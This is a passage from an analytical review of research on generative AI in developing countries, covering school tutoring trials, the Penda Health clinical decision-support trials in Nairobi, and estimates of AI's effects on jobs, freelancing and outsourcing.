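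Teachers played an active part in both the Nigeria and Sierra Leone trials. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of research on generative AI and mathematics, suggests that AI helps most when it is part of regular or teacher-led instruction. Both trials fit that view, but neither tested the same chatbot without a teacher.

### Better practice and worse exams in Türkiye

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, pupils practised, and then everyone took a closed-book exam on similar problems. The help available during practice varied between groups.

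Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers and was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table adds the estimated effects to the average scores of pupils with only books and notes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
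|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The journal version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, reports the exam result for GPT Base as a 17% reduction, which is about five marks out of 100, or 0.2 SD.

Pupils most often asked GPT Base for the answer, which it got right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that pupils did especially badly on exam problems like the ones it got wrong, as would be expected if its mistakes had misled them. They conclude that pupils were copying answers without learning the method. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't stop pupils from copying.

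Pupils with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. Surveys of whether pupils find a chatbot helpful are therefore poor evidence of learning.

This trial isolates the effect of AI better than the African school trials do, because all the groups had the same teaching time. Only pupils with AI had laptops, but both AI groups had them, so laptops can't explain the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. That difference could come from the rule against giving answers, the teachers' notes, or both.

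The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the trial measured what pupils had learned after minutes, not months. The pupils were also unusually well supported. In the main sample, 77% had two college-educated parents and 62% had private tutors. Pupils with nobody else to ask might use a chatbot differently.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did include a delayed test, but its participants were 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, both times without AI.

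Unrestricted access therefore doesn't always harm learning. The American students most often asked for explanations, while the Turkish pupils worked on problems with a single answer they could copy. The gain faded for the Americans who had AI write their essay. However, students chose how to use the tool, so these students may have been less interested to begin with.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

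Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks the notes as the clinician fills them in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal makes the clinician read a warning, for example about an unnecessary antibiotic, but the clinician still makes the decision.

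*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without a decision support tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. Rates that high suggest that the reviewers defined error broadly.

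The doctors judged each visit from written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more can make a visit look better even if the patient gets the same treatment. The largest fall, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history, where reviewers can't tell from the notes whether the clinician failed to ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. Pairs of doctors who reviewed the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the reviewers.

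In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower among clinicians with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached these clinicians, praised those who used the tool well and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. It had also made the software faster. The 13% reduction was measured after these changes, so it reflects the combined effect of the AI and the management campaign.

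Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than four in ten responded. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

### No clear improvement in patients' health

A second trial at Penda used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026.

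Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit.

The trial can't rule out a small benefit, because it was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure and clinicians' errors cause half of these failures. If AI prevented 13% of those errors, it would avoid only about one failure per 1,000 patients. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so AI could reduce errors with little change in patients' health.

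Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in specific practices, such as correct use of antibiotics for fever or treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they are a reason to doubt that care improved as much as the notes did.

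Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The reviewers judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. They had no extra incentives to use the tool, so this trial is a better guide to what a clinic gains from just switching it on. Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

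The AI cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, but that comparison excludes the cost of building and running the wider system. Penda's clinics were already well managed. Rural public clinics might have more to gain, but many would first need electronic records for the AI to read.

Neither study tested clinicians after taking the tool away, so it is unclear whether they would keep any improvement without it. In the first study, the share of visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians using the tool, which suggests that they learned to avoid some mistakes.

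### Evidence mostly in English

English is the main language of schooling and medicine in Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone and Kenya. The Nigerian programme even taught English, which is probably the subject best suited to a language model. A similar programme teaching history in Khmer could easily do worse.

The Turkish trial is only a partial exception. Schools in Turkey mostly teach in Turkish, but the GPT-4 instructions that Bastani and colleagues published are in English. The trial also covered mathematics, which relies less on language than most subjects do.

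Models handle the main written languages of Latin America and French-speaking Africa well, so differences in teachers, equipment and curricula may matter more there than language. The English-language results are a weaker guide for Viet Nam, Indonesia and especially Laos or Cambodia, because a tutor that explains fractions clearly in English may explain them less clearly in Lao.

De Simone and colleagues cite older trials in Ecuador, El Salvador and Cambodia that found gains from learning software, but those programs chose exercises from a prepared set instead of generating text. These trials support computer-based practice in those countries, but they can't show whether a chatbot would explain things well in Spanish or Khmer.

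Results from trials in English may not apply even to every pupil in an English-medium school. The stronger Nigerian pupils may have gained more partly because they read English better, although unfamiliarity with computers could also have limited the others' gains.

A Nairobi patient may describe symptoms in Swahili while the clinical officer writes the notes in English. AI Consult receives only the notes. In Viet Nam it would have to process Vietnamese notes, with local abbreviations and drug names, and follow Vietnamese treatment guidelines instead of the Kenyan ones that Penda put into its instructions. Penda's "shadow mode", in which the AI checks real notes but does not show its warnings to the clinicians treating patients, would be an inexpensive first test. Doctors in Hanoi could judge the warnings before any clinician relied on them.

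## Effects on jobs: estimates from task lists and early employment data

A trial can show that an AI assistant makes a worker faster, but not whether the employer then hires fewer people. Some economists estimate how many jobs consist of tasks that generative AI could do. They can do this for almost any country, but the estimates describe only potential effects. Others measure actual changes by comparing vacancies, payrolls or freelance contracts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but they can do this only for the kinds of work that leave such records.

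### From tasks to a share of jobs

To estimate exposure, researchers take a list of the tasks in each occupation and score each task by how well generative AI could do it. They then calculate the occupation's average score and how much the scores vary. AI could do most of the job if nearly all the tasks score high, but it is more likely to help a person who keeps the job if some score high and others low. Researchers then count the people employed in each kind of occupation.

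The table does this for an imaginary country with a million workers, using scores from 0 to 1.

| Occupation | Scores for four tasks | Average | More likely effect | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 | Automation | 50,000 |
| Teacher | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | Help with some tasks | 150,000 |
| Farmer | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | Little change | 800,000 |

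Here 5% of jobs are at risk of automation and 15% are likely to gain. In a richer country with 150,000 clerks, 200,000 teachers and 650,000 farmers, the shares would be 15% and 20%. A clerk has the same scores in both countries, so the whole difference comes from the mix of jobs.

In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a Polish research institute published the most widely used index of this kind for developing countries. It draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026, *Disruption without Dividend?*). It combines a survey of 1,640 workers with experts' judgements and scores from an AI model. The index sorts occupations into six categories, four of which count as exposed. In the most exposed category, almost every task scores high.

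The ILO estimates that 34% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, compared with 25% in upper-middle-income, 20% in lower-middle-income and 11% in low-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues applied the same index to more detailed employment surveys and got about 32% for high-income countries and 15% for low-income ones. Both estimates use the same exposure scores, so the difference between 11% and 15% for low-income countries comes from the employment data.

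### The World Bank's figures

The World Bank used this index for *World Development Report 2026*. Its press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), gives the four main results.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Likely to become more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
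| Exposed in either way | 20.7% | 32.9% |

The share of jobs at risk of automation in developing countries is less than a third of the share in rich countries, but the share that could benefit from generative AI is nearly as high.

The report's foreword, however, puts the share of jobs open to automation at "less than a tenth" in developing economies and "more than a third" in high-income ones. The first figure fits the 4.5% estimate for automation, but the second is far above the 14.2% estimate and close to the 32.9% for all exposed jobs. Chapter 4 also gives about a third as the share of rich-country jobs exposed in any way. The foreword therefore seems to compare automation alone in poor countries with total exposure in rich ones. When the same measure is used for both groups, rich countries have about 3.2 times the automation risk of poor countries and 1.6 times the total exposure.

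Although the rate is lower in developing countries, more jobs may be at risk there in total. These countries have 6.8 billion people, nearly five times as many as high-income countries. If similar shares of people work in both groups, 4.5% of jobs in developing countries is more than 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries.

These estimates also depend on the cutoff researchers use to count an occupation as exposed. The World Bank counts about a quarter of all occupations as exposed. It notes that Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) reported higher shares because they counted every occupation above the median, and that the ILO's scores would give similar results with that cutoff. None of these figures is a forecast, because the scores don't account for when employers would adopt AI or what new jobs it might create.

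### Jobs that could gain but lack a connection

In 2024, the ILO and the World Bank used an earlier version of the method in Latin America. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* reports that 26% to 38% of jobs were exposed, 2% to 5% were at risk of full automation, and 8% to 14% could become more productive. At least half of the exposed jobs were in neither of the last two groups, so the likely effect on them remained unclear. The newer index replaced this two-way split with graded categories.

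The study's most useful finding was that up to half of the jobs that could gain from AI, about 17 million, were held by people without adequate internet and computer access at work. For example, a nurse whose clinic has no internet can't use a chatbot to draft patient leaflets, even if the task suits one.

Gmyrek and colleagues found that, across the world, people in jobs at risk of automation usually have internet access, even in low-income countries, because they tend to work in offices. People in jobs that could benefit from AI are much more likely to be offline. The researchers conclude that developing countries may experience the disruption sooner than the benefits. This seems right for office work, though automation depends more on an employer's systems than on whether a clerk has internet access.

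The jobs at risk are also better than average. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, clerical work makes up a disproportionate share of good skilled jobs in poorer countries, and in today's rich countries it helped many women enter paid employment. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), in its review of the evidence, reports that exposure across Latin America is highest among women and among young, educated and formally employed workers. A loss of 4.5% of jobs could therefore matter more than losing the same number of average jobs.

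Job losses from generative AI might be hard to see in unemployment figures. A dismissed clerk in Lima with no unemployment benefit may start selling food on the street within weeks. A labour survey would still count her as employed, although she would have lost a formal job and probably much of her income.

### Task lists from richer countries

Most exposure indices use task descriptions written in the United States. The ILO's Polish list is an improvement, but Poland is also a high-income country. An index gives the same score to an accounts clerk in Warsaw, who may spend the day on spreadsheets and reports, and one in a small Bolivian town, who may spend it handling cash and paper receipts.

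Gmyrek and colleagues compared jobs across 46 countries using skills surveys in which workers described what they do. In developing countries, people did far less non-routine analytical work, such as solving unfamiliar problems, than people with the same job titles in rich countries. This was true even in occupations that the index rates as highly exposed. Since generative AI is most useful for analytical work, standard estimates probably overstate its effects in poorer countries, including the gains.

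American data can also enter an estimate through the weights used to average occupations' scores. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of caste and AI in India's graduate job market, uses one index that weights related occupations by how many Americans work in each. Suppose a group contains two occupations, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. If three-quarters of Americans in the group have the first job, the group scores 0.7. If only a quarter of Indians in the group do, the correct score for India is 0.5. The study also uses the ILO's scores, giving each occupation in a group equal weight, which avoids the American weights but still doesn't reflect how many Indians work in each occupation.

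### Cheap workers and cheap AI

An employer has little reason to automate a task if a person does it for less. Suppose an AI system that replaces one clerk costs $5,000 a year to set up, run and check. It saves the employer $25,000 a year where a clerk costs $30,000, but loses $2,000 a year where a clerk costs $3,000. Exposure scores are the same in both cases because they measure only whether AI could do the work.

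Low wages protect jobs less when many people do the same task. If the $5,000 system could replace 20 clerks at $3,000 each, the employer would save $55,000. A call centre or a large bank is therefore more likely to automate than a shop with one bookkeeper.

The World Bank reports that the price of processing a million tokens with a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. Most of the remaining cost of automation comes from connecting the model to a firm's systems and correcting its mistakes. Those costs can still make automation unprofitable for a small firm in Malawi, but a foreign company can spread them over millions of customers.

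### Whether exposure predicts use

The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* compares exposure scores with a sample of conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. More exposed occupations generally had higher use. Managers were the main exception, with high exposure but fairly low use. In middle-income countries, information and communications technology (ICT) workers accounted for 48% of use and teaching professionals for 24%. The analysis excludes low-income countries because too few of the conversations came from them.

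Anthropic's data are a weaker test of the indices than they appear. They record what a conversation was about, and an American list of tasks links that subject to an occupation. A pupil in Jakarta who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis could therefore count as a teacher, and a student debugging code for homework as a programmer. The data show that people use Claude for the kinds of tasks that the indices rate highly, but not that those people work in the corresponding occupations.

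Exposure explains only a small part of the difference in use between countries. According to the World Bank, internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, although exposure is only about three times as high.

Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, reports that an exposure measure for 141 countries predicts national adoption figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. But richer countries have both more office jobs, which raise their exposure scores, and more AI use, so exposure and adoption would rise together even if exposure had no influence on employers' decisions. Exposure scores are a reasonable guide to which occupations AI will affect first, but they predict poorly how soon this will happen in a particular country.

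### Vacancies in South Asia, China and elsewhere

Online job adverts are the quickest source of information on hiring. Huang and colleagues (2026), whose results the World Bank reports, used adverts from 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. They compared adverts for roles that AI could more easily replace with adverts for other roles, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Adverts for the more replaceable roles fell clearly in high-income countries. The estimated fall in the other countries was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

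The result is consistent with the lower rates of AI use in developing countries but doesn't rule out job losses there. Online adverts cover a small and unrepresentative part of the job market in a country where most people farm, trade or work for relatives. A few of the 42 countries could also have had a large fall that doesn't show in the average.

South Asia is one place where hiring does seem to have changed. The World Bank studied 196,202 firms and reports that job postings fell by 1.6% after ChatGPT's launch. According to the notes to its chart, the 1.6% is the estimated difference between a firm with fairly low exposure (the 25th percentile) and one with fairly high exposure (the 75th), not the total fall in postings. The result would be about the same if postings rose by 5% at the first firm and by 3.4% at the second.

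The World Bank also reports that monthly listings fell by about 20% for the South Asian white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest to replace. The two results are compatible because those occupations make up a small part of hiring. If they accounted for 8% of a firm's adverts, a 20% fall in those adverts would reduce the firm's total by 1.6%. In India the effect was largest for entry-level jobs.

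Hiring slowed more at South Asian firms with international connections than at local ones. The World Bank suggests that multinationals can more easily move automated work between countries, and that local firms may be slower to adopt AI. Weak demand abroad could also be a cause, since an Indian branch of an American software company would hire fewer people if its American customers cut their budgets.

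In China, job adverts from 2018 to 2024 show the largest losses in entry-level, well-paid and high-education positions, especially in bigger and richer cities. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes another finding from China that vacancies shifted towards jobs that need creativity, problem solving or research skills. Adverts for some office jobs can therefore fall while adverts for others rise.

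Some adverts are for jobs that AI has created. In the first half of 2025, the share of adverts asking for AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. India, Argentina, Brazil and Colombia had the highest shares among middle-income countries. Adverts for software developers, systems analysts and web developers made up 40% of those asking for AI skills in developing countries in 2024, so few of the new jobs would suit a displaced data-entry clerk.

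Job adverts also don't measure employment directly. A firm may advertise less because fewer staff are leaving, or post one advert for ten positions. Payroll records avoid this problem because they show how many people employers pay. Gmyrek and colleagues report that, in the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to less exposed work.

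The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on total employment. Both results can be correct, because if young people in the most exposed jobs make up 1% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment reduces total employment by only 0.13%. National employment figures in Brazil or India could also fail to show a serious problem for new graduates.

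### Freelancers who work for clients abroad

Online freelancing should show the effects of AI early, since clients can stop buying a service without dismissing anyone. It is also an important source of foreign income in countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers who use AI, summarises the evidence from freelancing platforms. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that, in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, posts seeking writers and programmers fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual jobs. After image generators arrived, posts for image work fell by 17%.

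Those figures combine freelancers from rich and poor countries. Betai and Chen (2026) separated the two in *Automation without Borders*, using data from a large platform where 91% of transactions cross a border. Most of the demand comes from the United States, Australia and Britain, and much of the supply from South Asia and other developing regions.

Betai and Chen asked a GPT model 100 times how well AI could do the tasks involved in each of more than 2,700 skills, and averaged the answers. English proofreading scored about 9 out of 10, genealogy about 3 and fashion modelling about 2. They then compared how demand for higher- and lower-scoring skills changed between January 2022 and December 2024.

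For a skill with average exposure, contracts going to developing countries fell by 34%, with no detectable effect for developed countries. The presentation gives two figures for the fall in the value of the work, 43% and 53%. Its regression results imply a little over 40%, and the 53% figure seems to come from reading a change in logarithms as a percentage.

The 34% compares a skill of average exposure with a hypothetical skill that AI can't help with at all, so it is not a fall in total outsourcing. A comparison between real skills is more useful, and the regression implies that contracts for proofreading fell by about 30% relative to contracts for genealogy. Part of such a relative fall can come from growth in the other skill. If one skill goes from 100 contracts to 85 and another from 100 to 115, the first has fallen by 26% relative to the second, but the total hasn't changed.

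The World Bank cites Betai and Chen's research for a 39% fall in jobs outsourced to developing countries in 2025. Their presentation uses data that end in 2024 and reports a 34% fall in contracts, so the World Bank's figure would have to come from a later version of the study or a different source.

Freelancers who stayed active had 37% fewer contracts, but each contract was worth 41% more on average, and their overall earnings didn't change significantly. But the number of active workers fell by 35%, and the top 1% increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. Clients seem to have stopped buying many simple tasks while paying more for complicated ones, which helps experienced developers in places like Lahore more than people who hoped to start with data entry.

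*Levelling the playing field*, a study from the National University of Singapore, examines whether ChatGPT helped freelancers who aren't native English speakers. It reports that in a falling market, these freelancers lost 1.5% fewer jobs than native speakers, improved their total earnings by 5.5% relative to native speakers, and won larger contracts. The study uses native speakers to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT affected them too and may have taken more work from them. The result shows that non-native speakers lost less than native speakers, but not that ChatGPT raised their income.

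This seems to conflict with Betai and Chen's finding that the losses were concentrated in developing countries, but the groups differ. Non-native speakers include Germans and Poles, while many freelancers in developing countries were educated in English. Better writing may also help a freelancer compete for the remaining jobs, even as clients use AI to do more of the work themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* points out that these platforms have far more workers than jobs. With so much competition, freelancers who finish faster may have to charge clients less.

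### Separating AI from interest rates and weak demand

ChatGPT's effects on jobs are hard to separate from those of other economic changes around the same time. The United States began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched, and technology companies were already cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. *AI and jobs* lists the business cycle, tighter monetary policy and global uncertainty as possible causes of the changes in hiring. These shocks affected programmers and marketing staff, whose jobs are also among the most exposed to AI.

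Comparing exposed jobs with others removes only the shocks that affect both equally. Suppose adverts for exposed jobs fall from 1,000 to 700 and adverts for other jobs fall from 1,000 to 900. The relative fall is 22%. But suppose that even without AI, higher interest rates would have reduced the exposed adverts to 800, because start-ups rely on borrowed money. AI's effect is then a fall from 800 to 700, or about 13%. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) explains that falling demand for exposed occupations is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

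Data from long before ChatGPT's launch would help show whether exposed and unexposed jobs used to rise and fall together. Betai and Chen's data begin in January 2022, only 11 months before the launch, and interest rates were rising for most of that time. The Chinese study has nearly five years of data from before the launch, but the end of China's Covid restrictions complicates its results and those of the study of new Chinese firms.

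Comparing when demand fell with when particular tools arrived provides better evidence. In Demirci and colleagues' data, demand for image work fell after image generators arrived, while demand for writing and coding fell after ChatGPT's launch. Higher interest rates are unlikely to have affected each kind of work at those points, although the tools arrived only months apart. Demand for translation and simple writing also fell steeply compared with demand for other freelance work that clients could postpone in a downturn. AI therefore very likely caused some of the losses on freelance platforms. The evidence is weaker for ordinary employment in South Asia, where the estimated effect is smaller and weak foreign demand could produce the same pattern.

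Earlier growth can also hide losses. From 2012 to 2023, mostly before ChatGPT, the most exposed sectors increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank. If employment in an industry used to grow 8% a year and now grows 3%, a study that compares it with its earlier trend will find a loss, even though more people work there than before. The slowdown may matter as much as layoffs would to someone leaving university.

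### Outsourcing in the Philippines

Few countries depend as much on work exposed to generative AI as the Philippines. Betai and Chen estimate that its outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people and accounts for 7% to 11% of GDP. India's outsourcing industry employs more than four million people, but India's economy is far larger.

The customer-support study described earlier found that an AI assistant helped agents, most of them in the Philippines, solve 15% more problems per hour. If clients have the same number of problems, a company needs about 13% fewer hours of work. If the lower cost leads clients to buy 15% more support, employment stays the same. The study measured productivity, not hiring, so it couldn't show which of these happens.

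That assistant, introduced in 2020 and 2021, also needed a person to send every reply. Newer AI agents can hold a whole conversation, including by voice, so a company that uses one for simple requests, such as password resets, may need no human agents for them. Findings about the older assistant are therefore a poor guide to how many people the industry will employ.

**Entry-level hiring.** Call centres can cut staff without layoffs because many agents leave each year. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and 300 leave. It must hire 300 people to keep its size, but only 150 to shrink by 15%. A 15% cut in employment therefore halves the number of openings for beginners, and new graduates would find it much harder to get a first job even though the company dismissed nobody. Hiring figures would show this problem sooner and more clearly than employment figures.

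AI could also increase the demand for beginners. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as more experienced agents who didn't, so a company might prefer to hire cheaper new staff. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) describes both possibilities. AI might spread experts' knowledge to less experienced workers and encourage rich countries to outsource more, or experienced workers might use it to automate entry-level tasks, which would reduce the work sent to low-cost countries.

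An industry's employment can fall while its exports grow, so rising exports wouldn't prove that jobs are safe. If sales to foreign clients rise by 5% and each worker produces 15% more at the same prices, employment falls by about 9%.

Studies of AI's effect on trade in services have reached different conclusions. Stapleton and O'Kane (2021), cited by the World Bank and published before ChatGPT's release, found that AI increased offshoring by raising productivity. Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect in American trade data, while Betai and Chen found large losses on a freelance platform. Freelance clients can leave after a single task, but a bank with a five-year call-centre contract can't, so larger outsourcing companies may see similar losses later, or their losses may never be as large.

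Optimists see AI as a coach for Filipino agents. *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* cites contact-centre coaching as an example of AI that adds to workers' abilities instead of replacing them. It also warns of "premature de-professionalization", in which poorer countries lose the chance to create skilled jobs before they have many. *World Development Report 2026* describes growing pressure on countries that rely on outsourcing. Optimists and critics disagree mainly about how much of the work clients will trust to AI alone, and an assistant's success with human agents is weak evidence of that.

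AI could weaken fluent English as an advantage for the Philippines, which has long been one of the country's main ones. If AI gives a worker in Viet Nam or Colombia equally fluent written English, clients have more countries to choose from. The NUS results are consistent with this, since freelancers with weaker English gained ground on native speakers. Real-time translation or accent software could extend the effect to phone calls. Filipino companies would then have to compete more on price, knowledge of a client's business, and the ability to handle problems that AI can't.

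### Losing jobs because clients abroad adopt AI

A country can lose jobs to AI even if almost nobody there uses it. Suppose 50,000 people in a country answer emails for foreign shops. AI can handle half of the emails, and shops that provide 40% of the work decide to use it. If the rest of the work stays the same, the loss is:

50,000 jobs × 50% of the work × 40% of demand = 10,000 jobs

The calculation doesn't include the country's own rate of AI use. Local wages also matter less than usual, because the foreign shop compares the cost of AI with the outsourcing company's full price, which covers offices, managers and profit as well as the agents' pay.

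Losses of export jobs can also reduce the incomes of people outside the export sector, because workers who lose these jobs spend less on food, transport and rent. High-skilled services can also contribute far more to growth than to employment. In Kenya, finance, ICT and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

AI's effects on jobs abroad can also reach a country through remittances. Murugan calculates that Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but that it becomes above average after accounting for remittances from Russia, which are worth 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. This probably overstates the risk, because it assumes that Tajik migrants are as exposed as Russia's economy as a whole, whereas those who work as bricklayers, for example, have little direct exposure. Remittances would still fall if AI caused wider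 job losses in Russia and reduced demand for new buildings there.

Foreign adoption can create jobs too. Equipment for AI, such as chips and electronics for data centres, rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of the exports, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. AI companies also pay hundreds of thousands of people to label data, though mostly for low wages. A new electronics job in Penang doesn't help a call-centre agent in Cebu, so gains in one developing country don't offset losses in another for the workers affected.

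A low national rate of AI use can make a country's jobs look safer than they are. Microsoft estimated that 6.5% of working-age people in Bangladesh and 26.3% in the United States used AI in the first half of 2025. The American rate matters more for a Bangladeshi freelancer who writes product descriptions for American shops, because those shops might use AI to write them instead.
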